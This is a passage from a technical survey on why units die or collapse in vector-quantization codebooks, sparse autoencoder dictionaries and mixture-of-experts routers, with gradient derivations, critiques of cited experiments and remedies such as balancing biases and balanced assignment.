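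Two context-binding latents in layer 12 point in opposite directions. In one document, the first was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, they were active on healthcare and a press conference, respectively.

Sun and colleagues steered Gemma with such pairs. The model continued a web text of at least 400 tokens, once without steering and once with each latent set to twice its earlier activation in that text. A second language model judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled. When steering changed the judgment, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12.

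For 11 of the highest-scoring pairs, the judge found only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same text. With passages from other texts, the share rose to 53–80%. These latents therefore seem to mark the current topic, whatever it is. But the figures come from the pairs where steering worked best, and the researchers can't rule out a general property too abstract for the judge to recognize.

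Their six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts, in which case critics would be right to call those latents defects. The evidence suggests that penalizing every frequently active latent is unwise, but it doesn't show that dense latents in general are meaningful.

### Two latents for one line

Most dense latents come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent,

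$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(a_i,a_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The score is close to 1 if another latent has nearly opposite vectors in both places. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but high scores occurred only for opposite ones.) Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held in GPT-2 as well as Gemma, and in TopK as well as JumpReLU SAEs.

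Gao and colleagues conjectured that some pairs of latents with opposite directions are symptoms of optimization failure. Dorrell (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, using a solvable case in which the data vary along a single line. A pair is the best solution in that case because activations can't be negative, so each latent can push only one way along its direction.

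Suppose a quantity in the model varies evenly between −1 and 1. One latent can represent it if the SAE's learned offset is −1 and the latent adds the rest, with an average activation of 1. If the offset is 0, two opposite latents add only the distance from 0, which averages 0.5. Both solutions can reconstruct the quantity exactly, but the pair's sparsity penalty is half as large.

TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so the calculation doesn't directly apply to them. A pair could still help, since a token near the middle of the range needs neither of the two, which frees a place for another latent.

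The pair is optimal only for the SAE's training objective. A reader who wants one entry per concept gets two entries for a single line, which Dorrell counts among the oddities the method imposes. AbsoluteTopK, a variant that ranks scores by absolute size and allows negative activations, needs only one latent for the line.

The dense latents waste little dictionary space. If 21 alphabet latents are 20% of the dense ones in Gemma's last layer, there are about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. The larger problem is how many are active on each token. Each of the 105 fires on more than 10% of tokens, so the average token has at least ten active dense latents, most of which are hard for a person to interpret.

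### How unevenly the best codebook uses its codes

The codebook with the smallest average squared error uses its codes unequally, and how unequally can be calculated precisely. The result goes back to Zador, and Gersho's *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization* (1979) gives a simple derivation. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the data in $d$ dimensions and $n(x)$ the number of codes per unit of volume near $x$, with $K$ codes in total.

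1. A cell near $x$ has a volume of $1/n(x)$, so its width is proportional to $n(x)^{-1/d}$. The average squared error inside it is about $c\,n(x)^{-2/d}$, where $c$ depends on the shape of the cell.
2. Averaged over the data, the error is
$$D=c\int p(x)\,n(x)^{-2/d}\,dx$$
3. In the best codebook, moving a few codes from one region to another can't reduce $D$. The benefit of an extra code, which is proportional to $p(x)\,n(x)^{-(d+2)/d}$, must therefore be the same everywhere. This gives $n(x)\propto p(x)^{d/(d+2)}$.
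4. A code's load is the density times the volume of its cell:
$$\text{load}\approx\frac{p(x)}{n(x)}\propto p(x)^{2/(d+2)}$$

If one region has eight times the data density of another, the best one-dimensional codebook places codes twice as close together in the denser region. Each cell there has half the width and eight times the density, so its code has four times the load. In 64 dimensions, load scales as density to the power 2/66, so the loads differ by a factor of only 1.07.

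For normally distributed data with equal variance in every direction, the same law gives the perplexity of usage as a share of the codebook size:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity}}{K}\approx\exp\!\left[-\frac d2\left(\ln\frac{d+2}{d}-\frac{2}{d+2}\right)\right]$$

Under this law, the best perplexity is 81% of the maximum in one dimension, 85% in three and 98.5% in 64. Raising perplexity to 100% would therefore slightly increase the error. But the shortfall from 100% is far too small to justify the collapses in earlier sections. In the ImageNet tests by Fang, Guo and colleagues, standard training reached only 2.2%, while their matching loss reached 95%, which is close to the law's optimum for such data.

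The law assumes there are so many codes that the density hardly changes within a cell. That is reasonable for 16,384 codes in three dimensions, but not in 64 dimensions, where splitting every dimension once would take $2^{64}$ codes. The 98.5% figure is therefore an extrapolation.

The law also assumes that the data have a smooth density, which is not always true. If a tenth of all image patches are the same plain white and produce the same encoder output, one code can represent them all without error. That code should have a load of 10% in any number of dimensions, so a high load is not proof of a fault.

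### A standing committee of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that a small group of experts, which they call a "standing committee", dominates in every subject. They argue that balancing losses may be working against a structure the model naturally develops. Builders of MoE layers often hope instead for experts that specialize by subject, such as mathematics or law.

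The study tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains. For each layer and domain, it averaged the weight the router gave to each expert. An expert was a candidate for the committee if it ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains. The committee consisted of the candidates with the best combinations of high and steady rank.

Each committee had one to five experts. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. In layer 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of 128 received 67.0%, and in layer 8 of OLMoE, two of 64 received 29.7%. On average, any two domains shared more than seven of OLMoE's top eight experts. The committee members tended to process question words, articles and prepositions, while technical terms were spread over many experts.

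The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever their subject. If the last token is nearly the same in law and chemistry, the same experts will probably process it in both, even if the rest of the prompt is routed to different experts.

They repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages. Small committees appeared again, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight, but their members were mostly different. In the 14 layers with published results, the web-text committees have 28 members in total, and only 8 of them also belong to the MMLU committee of the same layer. A few experts dominate within each kind of text, but the evidence that the same group dominates across all kinds is weak.

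The committees also change with the number of active experts. When Wang and colleagues reduced OLMoE from eight experts per token to six, only 39% of the original committee members remained. With four experts, 17% remained.

A masking test shows that the committee members matter, at least for answering these questions. Masking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut correct answers from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. The share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to at least 36%. These scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the masking seems to have disrupted answering itself as well as any knowledge. The researchers did not systematically mask other experts for comparison. Removing whichever experts have the most weight could do similar damage even if they had no special role across subjects.

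### Balance over the course of training

OLMoE's expert use looks less extreme when measured over all tokens. Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, ran 14 checkpoints from the model's training on the same 50 short texts (673 tokens). The entropy of the expert loads stayed between 90.5% and 92.2% of its maximum, which corresponds to a perplexity of 43 to 46 for 64 experts. MaxVio stayed between 3.0 and 3.4, so the busiest expert in a layer processed roughly half of all tokens.

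OLMoE's loads are therefore clearly uneven, but most tokens don't go to just a couple of experts. The unevenness persisted through training with a balancing loss, as we would expect on this view if some experts are more widely useful than others. With so few texts, though, some of the unevenness could come from the choice of texts.

The first version of this paper made the stronger claim that the router first balanced the experts and then, late in training, used them less evenly. Kiselev cites that version for a late shift "in favor of quality". The finding would have been important support for the view, but Mouzouni withdrew it in November 2026.

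The claim came from treating routing as a congestion game, in which tokens prefer good experts but avoid crowded ones. If $q_i$ is the router's average score for expert $i$ and $\mu_i$ is that expert's load, the model predicts

$$\mu_i\propto\exp(q_i-\kappa\mu_i)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how strongly crowding puts tokens off. In the first version, the estimate of $\kappa$ rose from 14 to between 36 and 39, and later fell from 27 to 9.

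The estimate was wrong because it divided the scores by their average absolute size. Adding the same number to every expert's score leaves routing unchanged but changes that average. At one checkpoint, adding 0, 0.5 and 1 gave estimates of 31.5, 76.0 and 46.8 for the same routing. The apparent relaxation mostly reflected this shared shift in the scores.

In the corrected analysis, crowding adds almost nothing to the fit once the softmax temperature can vary. When loads are fairly even, a crowding effect of $\kappa$ looks nearly the same as raising the temperature from 1 to $1+\kappa/64$, so average loads can't distinguish the two. That leaves no evidence from OLMoE that routers give up balance late in training to gain quality.

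### Experts that are always on

Some designs build in uneven use. A *shared expert* processes every token, and its output is added to that of the routed experts. According to Li, DeepSeekMoE introduced shared experts to hold the knowledge that all tokens need.

The argument for shared experts is that they resolve a conflict in ordinary routing. If every token needs some basic grammar, either one routed expert learns it and processes every token, which a balancing loss penalizes, or many experts each learn their own copy. A shared expert avoids both problems because it processes every token by design and the balancing loss doesn't apply to it.

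The popularity of shared experts doesn't prove this argument, because they also have a practical advantage. A device can compute the shared expert while it waits for data about the routed ones. Shared experts aren't essential either. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 routed experts per layer and no shared one, and its builders relied on balancing over a large global batch to let common abilities form among the routed experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and still showed strong committees among its routed experts.

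How unevenly a model can use its experts on a given text depends on how much text the balancing loss covers. If the loss applies to each sequence, even a text entirely about algebra has to spread its tokens over all the experts. If it applies to a large batch, that text can use a few experts heavily, as long as other texts use the others. Li describes a remaining tension between specialization, which may be uneven, and hardware, which runs best when every device has the same amount of work. Builders may therefore have good reason to enforce more balance than the data call for.

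### Units that never fire

An argument for uneven use does not by itself justify dead units. In the codebook law, codes in sparse regions have smaller loads, but none has a load of zero. Defending dead units requires the further claim that the model has more units than there are things to represent.

For codebooks, the claim is almost never true. Fang, Mou and colleagues proved that the best codebook uses every code unless fewer codes could reproduce the data exactly. That exception is rare. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, for example, CelebA-HQ gave about 123 million encoder outputs for 8,912 codes. A collapsed codebook can look sufficient because the encoder learns to produce outputs near the few codes that remain. The outputs' lack of variety is then a result of the collapse and can't justify it.

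For SAEs, the answer depends on what counts as something to represent. Under the training objective, there is nearly always more to represent. Dorrell shows that a wider dictionary keeps dividing the data more finely until every direction in which a data point lies has its own latent. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, yet have no interesting structure. A latent can therefore be alive without representing a concept a person would recognize.

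A dictionary could in principle have more latents than there are concepts to represent, but the best-known cases of dead latents don't fit that explanation. Most latents in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary were dead, while many rare concepts still had no latent of their own. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on GPT-4 using methods to prevent dead latents, and only 7% were dead. The explanation is more plausible for the genome model Evo1, whose activations vary in very few directions. Whitening those activations can keep more of the dictionary's latents alive, but it is unclear whether the additional latents would represent anything except noise.

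This view is hardest to defend for experts, because an expert can learn almost any function and so could nearly always be useful. In tests by Shazeer and colleagues, a balancing penalty clearly improved the model with 256 experts, so the underused experts had something useful to learn.

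## Whether the three failures share one cause

Selection feedback, bad starting positions and drift each explain some collapses better than others. The three failures could still share one cause if unselected units learn nothing in codebooks, dictionaries and expert layers alike. The gradients show how far this is true.

### What reaches an unselected unit

Over a batch, the codebook loss gives code $e_j$ the gradient

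$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_j}=2\sum_{x:\,k(x)=j}\big(e_j-z_e(x)\big)$$

where $k(x)$ is the index of the code that $x$ selects. If no input selects the code, the sum is empty and the gradient is zero. The same vector determines both the code's score and its contribution to the output, so neither can change. The code can return to use only if the encoder's outputs or the other codes move.

For an SAE latent with encoder row $w_i$ and decoder column $d_i$, let $r$ be the gradient of the loss at the reconstruction. Then

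$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i}=z_i\,r,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\mathbf 1[z_i>0]\,(d_i\cdot r)\,(x-b_{\text{pre}})$$

Both are zero when the latent is inactive. But all latents share the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, and training keeps updating it from the error that the active latents leave. If the offset changes by $\Delta b$, an inactive latent's score changes by $-w_i\cdot\Delta b$, so the latent can become active again even though its own weights have not changed.

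An expert's weights get a gradient only from tokens that the expert processes. Whether the router's row for an unselected expert also stands still depends on how the layer computes its gates. Suppose the softmax covers all experts and gives them probabilities $p_i$, which serve directly as the gates of the selected set $S$. For an expert $j$ outside $S$, the gradient on its logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}=-p_j\sum_{i\in S}p_i\,E_i(x)\cdot\nabla_y L$$

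This formula does not contain the output of expert $j$, so training changes the router's row for expert $j$ without using any information about that expert. If the selected experts are reducing the loss, the products $E_i(x)\cdot\nabla_yL$ are negative, and training lowers $h_j$ even if expert $j$ would have done better. If they are increasing the loss, $h_j$ rises.

If the softmax covers only the selected experts, the logit $h_j$ of an unselected expert does not affect the output and gets no gradient. Rescaling the selected gates to add up to 1 has the same effect, because the denominator of the full softmax cancels.

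A balancing loss can restore a signal to the row in either case. A common form is $\alpha N\sum_i f_iP_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, $P_i$ is its average softmax probability over all $N$ experts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Training treats $f_i$ as a constant, so one token in a batch of $T$ contributes

$$\frac{\alpha N}{T}\,p_j\Big(f_j-\sum_i f_i\,p_i\Big)$$

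to the gradient on $h_j$. This is negative for an underused expert, so training raises its logit. But the factor $p_j$ makes the push very weak for an expert that the router has almost ruled out. With two experts and the same loads, it is about 25 times weaker when the probabilities are 99% and 1% than when they are equal.

In all three components, an unselected unit's contribution to the output gets no training. Its chance of being selected next time can still change, though the mechanism differs between them.

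### Why the same loss of signal matters more in some components

Even when all units are used equally, the time between updates differs greatly among codebooks, sparse dictionaries and expert routers. In the image models in *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), each image has 256 tokens and each token selects one of 65,536 codes, so the average code is updated once every 256 images. A TopK dictionary with 8,192 latents and 64 active per token uses each latent about once every 128 tokens. The largest model described in *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) runs 12 of 460 experts on each token, so the average expert is used about once every 38 tokens. Missing an update also harms a code far more than it harms an expert.

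Each input is also assigned to only one code, so when a code dies, its neighbors take over everything it represented. Latents and experts add their outputs together, so several can share an input, and when one dies, another need not take over its whole role.

The other half of selection feedback, the claim that winners keep winning, depends on the size of the unit. Averaging over many inputs holds back a winning code but not a winning expert. A latent is closer to a code because, although its activation can vary, it can contribute only one direction.

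Finally, codebooks and expert layers usually train together with the networks that supply their inputs, while an SAE usually trains on the activations of a model that has already been trained. Comparing the two cases is the simplest way to test the drift view.

### Holding the inputs still

SAEs have dead latents even though their inputs don't drift, so drift can't be necessary for units to die. Simon and colleagues found that many of these latents are dead before the first training step, so selection feedback can't have initially made them inactive. Neither drift nor feedback therefore explains every case, but these findings don't show how much each contributes in codebooks and expert layers.

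For codebooks, the follow-up work on drift makes a more modest claim than the original. Lu, Koyun and colleagues called the moving encoder the fundamental cause of collapse, while Lu, Guo and colleagues call it "a key driver". They also propose that collapse speeds up drift. As codes die, the gap $\epsilon=z_q-z_e$ between an encoder output and its code grows. The straight-through estimator computes the decoder's gradient at $z_q$ but applies it at $z_e$, which puts an error of about

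$$J^{\top}H\,\epsilon$$

into the encoder's gradient. Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to its parameters, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to that output. A larger gap can therefore make the gradient less accurate. It doesn't follow that the encoder moves faster, since an inaccurate gradient can be smaller than the correct one as well as larger.

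Their training method freezes the encoder once the average commitment loss has gone 10 epochs without a new low. The finished model used all 65,536 codes on ImageNet, compared with 1.4% for a standard model. This is weak evidence about the effect of freezing, because the first stage of training had already pulled unselected codes toward the data and replaced dead ones. A direct test would start two models from the same k-means codebook and freeze the encoder in only one. Huh and colleagues have in effect run the half of this test without freezing, and most codes fell out of use after a single step.

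For expert layers, *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. A router used the internal state of MOMENT, a pretrained network for forecasting data such as electricity use and weather, to divide inputs among five experts, each a small forecasting module. With MOMENT frozen, the routing entropy on three datasets was between 0.49 and 0.63, equivalent to using 1.6 to 1.9 experts equally. An even split among all five would give 1.61. When the last four of MOMENT's eight blocks were trained along with the router, the entropy fell to zero on all three.

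The router developed a strong preference even with fixed inputs, and moving inputs turned that preference into complete collapse. The mechanism probably also differs from codebook drift, in which the inputs move away from the codes, because here the inputs move toward the favored expert. Phan and colleagues analyze a simple model with two experts and a linear network in front of them. The favored expert has more influence on the network's training, so the network changes to suit that expert. The expert's loss then falls faster, and the router favors it even more. Freezing the network breaks this part of the loop.

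Another cause, according to the paper, is normalization. MOMENT subtracts the mean of each stretch of data and divides by its standard deviation, so a calm period and a volatile one can look alike to the router. When this normalization was switched off and the same four blocks were trained, entropy rose to between 0.66 and 1.32. Giving the router the raw data instead of MOMENT's internal state also kept several experts in use.

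Two of the paper's controls don't fit the idea that missing information alone explains the collapse. When the router received raw data normalized the same way, forecasts became 60% to 88% worse, but entropy stayed high. When the researchers added the missing means and standard deviations back to MOMENT's internal state, routing still collapsed in 11 of 18 configurations. It seems more likely that normalization raises the risk of collapse, and that much of the problem comes from routing on an internal state that keeps changing.

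A smaller example also points to the router's inputs as a possible cause. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition system that came to use the equivalent of only 1.88 of its seven experts. Sharing information between the different kinds of input before routing restored the variety of experts used, but not the accuracy. The training set had fewer than 4,000 utterances, and accuracy varied by 13 points between runs with the same settings.

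### Experts that start as copies

The usual explanation for selection feedback in expert layers is that favored experts train faster and become better. Shazeer and colleagues could not separate this effect from the router's learning because both happened at once. Sha (2026) separated them in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, mainly because there wasn't enough memory to train the experts.

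Sha started from a video generator with about 5 billion parameters and 30 layers. In each layer, two exact copies of the original feed-forward network became the routed experts, and a router sent each token to one of them. A shared expert, which began as very small random noise, processed every token. Only the routers and shared experts learned. The copies stayed frozen, so neither could be better than the other at any point.

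Routing still collapsed in about a third of the layers within 5,000 steps, and the collapse was probably sudden and nearly complete. In the first layer, Sha lists the less-used copy's share as 36.4% after 1,000 steps, 18.3% after 2,000, 12.2% after 3,000 and 7.3% after 5,000. Multiplying each share by the number of steps gives nearly the same result every time, between 363 and 367, as it would if the shares were cumulative and the copy received almost no tokens after step 1,000. Several other layers have the same pattern from step 2,000 onward.

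The result deserves some caution because it comes from one researcher's runs with a batch size of one. The paper also reports the same six figures for skewed layers under two different types of router, so at least one of the two tables must be mislabeled. This makes Sha's claims about which depths collapse hard to trust.

Sha attributes the collapse to a spiral in which the neglected expert gets no gradient. But the favored expert got none either. The gates offer a more plausible explanation. In the published router code, the softmax covers both copies and the layer doesn't rescale the winner's gate. If $F(x)$ is the output of either copy and $s(x)$ is that of the shared expert, the layer returns

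$$y=s(x)+g\,F(x),\qquad g=\max(p_1,p_2)$$

At the start, $s(x)$ is close to zero and $g$ is close to 0.5, so the layer produces about half the output the rest of the model needs. Raising the gate of whichever copy won reduces the error, so training reinforces the router's arbitrary choices. Because tokens share a common direction, a choice made for one token can spread to others. In Xu and colleagues' equations, every expert contributes, so identical experts would give the router no gradient, because moving probability between copies would not change the output.

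This explanation fits a run in which a configuration error gave the shared expert the full weights of the original network, and fewer than 10% of layers collapsed. Such a layer's output is too large at the start, so *lowering* the winner's gate reduces the error and moves the router back toward an even split. Sha instead proposes that a layer can use both copies only once its shared expert has become capable. Doubling the routed output at the start, while leaving the shared expert as noise, would help decide between the two explanations. If the gates cause the collapse, most of it should disappear.

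Sha says the converted model initially gave exactly the same output as the original. This doesn't fit the gate explanation, because a single copy with a gate of 0.5 could not reproduce that output. The code and the description therefore conflict about how the layer worked.

Sha raised the balancing coefficient from 0.01 to 0.2, but this didn't prevent the collapse. The reason could be that the balancing gradient contains the factor $p_j$, so even a coefficient 20 times larger may have little effect once the router is nearly certain.

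With a simpler linear router, about 26 of the 30 layers looked balanced after 2,000 steps. Since the experts were identical and frozen, this balance added no variety among them. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) notes more generally that a router can be both balanced and confident even when its experts all compute the same function.

Shravan reports a similar collapse among copies that could learn. To enlarge a language model from 20 experts to 460, Shravan cloned each expert into slightly altered versions. With ordinary top-$k$ selection, the number of dead experts rose from 27 to 168 within a few hundred steps. The ten busiest experts together had only about 10% of the load, so a few experts had not taken over the layer. Instead, within each family of clones, the one that gained an early lead drew the load away from the others.

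When experts started from the same copies but were selected at random according to their probabilities, none died. This is good evidence that the selection rule mattered, because the starting weights were the same. But random selection gives even a poor expert an occasional token, so it prevents death partly by definition. A stronger test would return to top-$k$ selection later and count the dead experts again. Shravan notes that these figures come from records of training sessions, not saved logs, and that the released model started from a different kind of copy.

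Holding the router fixed instead of the experts would test the other half of the loop. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) builds a router from the experts' weights, with no training. Its directions stay perpendicular in every layer, while the rows of OLMoE's learned router grow more similar in deeper layers. This comparison measures the similarity of rows, not whether experts go unused, so it doesn't show whether a fixed router would prevent experts from dying.

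### Which causes have evidence behind them

The tests below come closest to isolating a cause, either by changing it directly or by excluding a rival.

| System | Cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | Codes in the wrong place | Fang and colleagues fitted new codebooks to a frozen encoder | 0.2% of codes in use, or 99.6% with a matching loss |
| Codebook | Moving inputs | Huh and colleagues began with every code in use and trained normally | Fewer than half in use after one step |
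| SAE | Latents in the wrong place | Simon and colleagues centered the data before training | Initial deaths on AlphaFold3 fell from 98% to below 5% |
| SAE | No signal to dead latents | Simon and colleagues froze the shared offset | Latents with always-negative scores never recovered |
| Expert layer | Router reinforcing its own choices | Sha froze two identical experts | About a third of layers favored one copy |
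| Expert layer | Moving inputs | Phan and colleagues let the network before the router train | Routing entropy fell from about 0.5 to zero |

The evidence that bad positions are a cause is more confounded for codebooks than for SAEs, because the matching loss also trains unused codes. Dead latents also have causes not listed in the table, such as a strong sparsity penalty or a high learning rate.

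Expert layers have no equivalent of the centering test, and the closest evidence comes from models that were already trained. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that gpt-oss-20b tends to route unrelated prompts to the same experts, and that it did so less when they removed the fixed formatting around each prompt. Some other models did not show this tendency even when their internal states were similar across prompts. A shared direction in the inputs may therefore contribute to uneven routing, but it isn't enough to cause it alone.

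### A common trap with different ways in

The evidence best fits the claim that units lose their training signal in all three failures, but that the initial cause of the loss differs. In a sparse dictionary, an offset can cut off a latent before training begins. In a codebook, changes in the encoder can cut off a code that was in use. A router can cut off an expert that is as good as its rival.

The three failures share a cause, but it explains only part of the collapse. Each component selects a few units and trains only those, so the rest get no training signal. This is true of almost any sparse component, including ones that never collapse. It also doesn't make death permanent, since latents that merely lose the TopK competition often return. The lost signal explains why an unused unit can't make itself more likely to be selected, but other changes determine whether it stays unused.

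A randomized experiment could refute even the claim that lost signal keeps units dead. In each system, researchers would wait for units to die, pick half of them at random, and train those for a fixed period on a small sample of inputs as if the model had selected them. For an expert, they would also need to train its row in the router. The model would not use the treated units' outputs during that period, so the treatment would not affect anything else. The claim would be false if the treated units returned to use no more often than the untreated ones.

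Another test is needed to check whether the initial causes differ. All three components would start with every unit in use and train on centered inputs that stay fixed. If the causes differ, some routers should still stop using some experts, while few codes or latents should die as long as the sparsity penalty and learning rate are moderate. Similar death rates in all three would suggest a common trigger not covered by the current explanations.

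## Remedies that change which units are selected

If an unused unit stays unused because it gets no training signal, the most direct remedy is to select it more often. Ways to do this include adding a bias to the unit's score, guaranteeing it a quota of inputs, and adding a loss that penalizes uneven use.

### A handicap for frequent winners

The balancing bias goes back to the conscience rule that DeSieno proposed for competitive learning in 1988. The rule holds two contests for each input. In the first, the unit closest to the input wins and becomes the network's output, and a running average $p_i$ records how often unit $i$ wins. The second contest decides which unit learns, and it corrects each unit's squared distance by a bias:

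$$\text{learner}=\arg\min_i\big(\lVert w_i-x\rVert^2-b_i\big),\qquad b_i=C\left(\frac1N-p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of units and $C$ sets the strength of the bias. A unit that wins more than its share gets a negative bias, which increases its effective distance from the input. DeSieno used 15 units and $C=10$, so a unit that never wins has a bias of 10/15, or 0.67. This unit can learn from an input even if its squared distance is up to 0.67 greater than that of a rival with exactly its fair share of wins. As the unit moves toward the data and starts to win the first contest, its bias shrinks toward zero.

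The simulations used one-dimensional data. Each input was the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so most inputs were close to 0, while all 15 units started at 0.5. With ordinary competitive learning, which DeSieno calls Kohonen learning, the units still won clearly uneven shares of the inputs after 32,000 steps. With the conscience rule, the shares were about equal after 3,200 steps. At two other learning rates, several units never won without the rule.

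DeSieno then left a gap in the data between 0.2 and 0.4, with all the units starting on the same side of it. Without the conscience rule, only one unit crossed the gap in 16,000 steps, and it won every input on the far side. If the gap only removed the inputs in that range, about 69% of the remaining inputs were on that side. With the conscience rule, the gap caused no problem, so the rule can correct a poor initialization as well as interrupt selection feedback.

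DeSieno considered equal shares optimal for vector quantization. They do maximize the information in each code, but they don't quite minimize the average error.

### The same idea in expert layers

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, add a bias to each expert's score and update it after every batch:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar c-c_i)$$

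Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received in the batch, $\bar c$ is the average over experts, and the step size $u$ is 0.001. The router selects experts by their biased scores but computes the gates from the original scores, so a bias can get an expert selected without giving it more weight in the output.

This bias accumulates, unlike DeSieno's, which returns to zero once a unit wins its share without help. An expert's bias can stay large throughout training if the router keeps scoring that expert low. Equal loads are then evidence only that the bias is working, because the router's own scores can still be unequal.

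The bias also helps experts with very low router scores, which a balancing loss can barely help. An expert's bias rises by 0.001 per batch however low its score is. The scores here are sigmoids between 0 and 1, so an expert whose score is 0.1 too low for selection should get its first tokens within about 100 batches.

Using the bias instead of a balancing loss lowered MaxVio from 0.72 to 0.04 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.52 to 0.04 in one with 3 billion. Test perplexity improved much less, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

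The form of the update hardly mattered. Steps proportional to the load error reduced MaxVio further, to as little as 0.028, but made perplexity slightly worse. Multiplying the scores by a bias instead of adding one also made perplexity slightly worse. The step size mattered more. At 0.0001 the loads took a long time to even out, and at 0.01 the biases fluctuated late in training.

*Quantile balancing*, which Su proposed in February 2026, removes the step size altogether. For each token, it finds the score an expert would have needed for selection and subtracts the expert's actual score. The result is the bias that would have been just enough. If an expert should get two of every ten tokens, and its smallest shortfalls on ten tokens are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its next bias is 0.3. (The other biases change at the same time, so the loads don't come out exactly equal.)

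Large models train on many devices, so no single device has the shortfalls for the whole batch. According to *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026), earlier versions either averaged the devices' separate quantiles or, in the Kimi K3 model, estimated the overall quantile from a histogram. The paper's method finds the overall quantile exactly by counting the shortfalls in each of 256 coarse ranges and then subdividing the range that contains the quantile.

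Neitemeier and colleagues compared the exact version with averaging in a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts, six of them active per token. MaxVio in the worst layer fell from 0.92 to 0.74, and prediction error fell on all six benchmarks. They tested only one model size with one random seed, and didn't compare their method with the simpler sign update, which DeepSeek-V3 uses. They report MaxVio for the worst layer, while Wang and colleagues average it over layers, so we can't tell from these figures which method balances better.

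A related correction tracks scores instead of wins. In *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026) subtract a multiple of each expert's running average logit from its current logit. A multiple of 1 removes the part of the logit that comes from the tokens' shared direction, much as centering does for an SAE. They combine the correction with a balancing loss and two other penalties, so their results don't isolate its effect.

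The balancing bias began with codebooks, since DeSieno's conscience rule was a method for vector quantization. The papers on neural codebooks and SAEs discussed in earlier sections use other remedies. The conscience rule should carry over to a VQ model fairly easily, because the decoder would still receive the nearest code and the bias would only change which code is updated.

Dead units are harder to revive with a selection bias in a TopK SAE. On AlphaFold3, about 98% of latents are dead at initialization, including 39% of all latents whose scores are never positive. If the SAE also sets negative scores to zero, those 39% would have zero activation even when selected, so they would still learn nothing. A bias could help only the other 59%, which have positive scores but never rank high enough to be selected.

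### Assigning inputs in equal shares

Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, give every expert exactly the same number of tokens. They treat routing as an assignment problem and choose the assignment with the highest total score under that constraint. This needs no balancing loss or extra hyperparameters.

Suppose a router must assign two tokens to experts A and B. The first token scores 5 for A and 4 for B, and the second scores 5 for A and 1 for B. Ordinary routing sends both to A. If each expert must take one token, the highest total score is 9, from sending the first token to B and the second to A. The opposite assignment gives 6.

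A bias of 2 on expert B produces the same result, since the first token then scores 6 for B and the second only 3. Neitemeier and colleagues prove that, for any table of scores, some set of biases makes each token's top choices match the best balanced assignment, apart from ties. A balancing bias is therefore an approximate solution to the assignment problem, with the advantage that it comes from earlier batches, so the problem need not be solved for the current one.

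The constrained k-means of Bradley, Bennett and Demiriz is an older version of the same idea for codebooks. It requires a minimum number of points per cluster instead of equal shares. Balanced assignment is a special case of optimal transport, the problem of moving quantities from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. OptVQ, a 2024 method for image models, replaces nearest-code search with optimal transport, and its paper reports full use of the codebook.

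However, giving every code an exactly equal share of the inputs can waste codes. If a tenth of all image patches were identical, about 100 of 1,000 codes would have to represent that one patch.

A fixed assignment rule avoids selection feedback because no router is learned. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) assigns tokens to experts with a hash function, which always sends the same word to the same expert. This method matched or beat BASE layers and another learned router, and random, balanced hashes worked best. This suggests that much of the benefit from learned routers at that time came from keeping all the experts in training rather than from choosing well among them.

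### Letting units choose their inputs

In *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022) had experts select tokens instead of tokens selecting experts. Each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number. All experts therefore have equal loads by design, but a token can end up with several experts or none. In the paper's tests, training converged more than twice as fast as with two earlier routers that let tokens choose.

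The method is seriously flawed for models that generate text because an expert's choice among the tokens of a passage depends on the later ones. If two tokens compete for an expert's only place, whether the first gets it reveals something about the second. During training, this leak could help a language model predict the next token, and during generation the later tokens don't exist yet.

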